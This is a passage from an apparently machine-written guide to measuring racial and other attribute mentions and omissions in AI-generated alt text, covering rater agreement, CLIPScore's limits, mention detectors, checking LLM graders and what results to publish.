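Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each person answers "needed" 15% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61. When one person answers "needed", the other agrees only two times in three, and the harmful omission rate depends on those cases.

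Some disagreement among raters reflects real differences between readers, and a majority vote would hide it. The developer can instead give each case a weight *r*, the share of raters who consider the attribute needed. The harmful omission rate is the total of *r* over the descriptions that omit the attribute, divided by the total of *r* over all descriptions. If every rater thinks race is needed for one picture and two in five think so for another, omitting it only from the second gives 0.4/1.4, or 29%. The needless mention rate uses 1 − *r* as the weight and counts the descriptions that mention the attribute.

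Blind readers are the best judges of harmful omission in alt text because it harms them. They can't see what a description has left out, so the developer has to give them a list of what the picture shows and ask which details they would want on that page. The people described are better judges of needless mention. If the two groups disagree about a picture, the developer should report both answers, because averaging them would hide a choice about whose interests come first.

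Sighted raters can still help. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rated image descriptions in the context of a Wikipedia article, and the two groups' ratings were significantly correlated. But blind raters tended to prefer longer descriptions, while length made no difference to sighted raters, who might therefore undervalue the extra words that describe someone's appearance.

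### Caption scores and blind readers

Developers often use automatic scores because human ratings are slow and expensive. Several older scores count the words a caption shares with captions written by people. Since the people who wrote COCO's captions mentioned race far more often for Black people, a model could score higher by copying that habit.

*CLIPScore* (2021) needs no human captions. It uses CLIP to turn the picture and the text into lists of numbers and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It is good at detecting captions that belong to another picture. In *Context Matters*, shuffling the descriptions among the images lowered the average score from 0.73 to 0.43.

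Among accurate descriptions, though, CLIPScore was almost unrelated to blind readers' overall ratings. The correlation was 0.075, where 1 would be a perfect match. The ratings depended about as much on whether the details were relevant to the article as on how well the readers could imagine the picture, and CLIPScore doesn't take the article into account. Adding the article to the formula raised the correlation to 0.201, which is still weak. The study covered only 68 descriptions and didn't examine race, gender or age separately.

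The CLIPScore paper tested the metric on alt text from Twitter, but the raters were sighted experts, who, the paper acknowledged, can't directly judge how useful a text is to a blind person. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) trained CLIP further on the Wikipedia collection of captions and alt text, which brought its scores closer to people's ratings. That training also ignored the article around the image. *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions* (2025) built a new score directly from the preferences of blind and low-vision people.

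CLIP also tends to give higher scores to text that names race when the face is Black or Asian, but does so less consistently when the face is white. A developer who picks the captions with the highest CLIPScore could therefore be selecting captions that mention race more often for Black and Asian people than for white people.

### Detecting a mention

Before calculating any rate, the developer needs a way to tell whether a description states race. A word list is easy to apply and inspect, but "white" can describe a shirt and "Black" can be a surname. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with double meanings when they used word lists to look for demeaning terms in captions. In one set of 14,560 captions, they estimated that 28 contained a demeaning word, but the figure could range from seven to 613 depending on which meanings they counted.

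Two detection methods can even give opposite results on whether a change helped. In their steering study, Ratzlaff and colleagues also asked LLaVA to rewrite its answers without bias. On one set of generated pictures, mentions of race rose from 790 to 1,405 per 1,000 answers by their count of word pairs, but fell from 235 to 153 by GPT-4o's count. A developer who had used only one method would have been confident in the result, whichever method it was.

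What counts as a mention also matters, since physical descriptions can suggest a gender, as Wan and colleagues found. Counting category terms, appearance terms and indirect hints ("grandfather", "urban") separately would show whether a model had merely replaced one kind with another.

### Model graders and how to check them

A model can grade thousands of descriptions if it has a written rubric. For needless mention, the rubric might have the model read the page's purpose, quote any words that state race, and then decide whether the reader would lose anything without those words. The rubric should include borderline examples and require the quotes, so that a person can check them. Panda and colleagues' grader compared two descriptions without seeing the picture. That is enough to find a change in tone, but a grader needs the picture, or reliable labels for it, to recognise an omission or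 a wrong guess.

To check how well the grader works, people should label a sample that includes enough cases from every group and context. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) checked 198 answers, chosen to cover each topic and attribute, and got three human ratings for each. The grader's scores correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. These figures were higher than the agreement between one person and another, but the comparison favors the grader because its scores were compared with an average of three ratings, which contains less noise than a single rating.

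*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) makes a fairer comparison. It leaves out one human rater at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining raters, with some allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters. When rating summaries, GPT-4o passed for coherence but failed for consistency, although its correlation with people was higher for consistency. A grader may likewise be able to judge needless mentions but not harmful omissions, so each ability needs its own check.

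A grader can also agree well with people overall but poorly on one label. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three models judged whether two database entries described the same thing, and their kappas with human raters were between 0.74 and 0.87. But among the pairs that did match, their scores correlated with people's at only 0.23 to 0.41, partly because people had given all of those pairs high scores that varied little. For captions, it is clearer to report how many needless mentions the grader missed and how many acceptable descriptions it wrongly flagged.

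A grader's small error rates matter when needless mentions are rare. Suppose 5% of a model's descriptions contain a needless mention, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 9.25% of all descriptions, nearly twice the true rate. The developer can correct the figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) = 0.05.

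The correction has to use separate error rates for each group. If the grader wrongly flags 10% of acceptable descriptions of Black people and 5% of those of white people, the measured gap will be almost five points even for a model that treats both groups alike. The developer can check for this difference by running a swap test on the grader. The developer can also insert "Asian" or "elderly" into 100 captions where it doesn't belong and count how many the grader flags.

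### What a developer should publish

Outsiders can't interpret a score without knowing the rule behind it, so the developer should publish the rule and the defaults for each setting. The results should give the mention rate, needless mention rate and harmful omission rate for each group and type of page, with a range for each figure and the number of independent scenes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* also recommends publishing the differences between models tested on the same questions, with the standard error of each difference. Publishing the results for each scene, along with any pictures whose subjects consent, would let others run the paired test.

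The developer should also state who labelled the cases, how well the labellers agreed, how the detector defines a mention and how often the grader was wrong. Publishing a few dozen randomly chosen failures would help readers judge whether the errors are trivial. Keeping part of the test set private makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

Testers should report the exact model and the instructions it received, because a new version or one changed line in a prompt can alter every rate. A developer who updates the model should rerun the whole test, including the cases where readers need the attribute. If complaints about needless mentions prompted the update, harmful omissions are the errors most likely to have increased.
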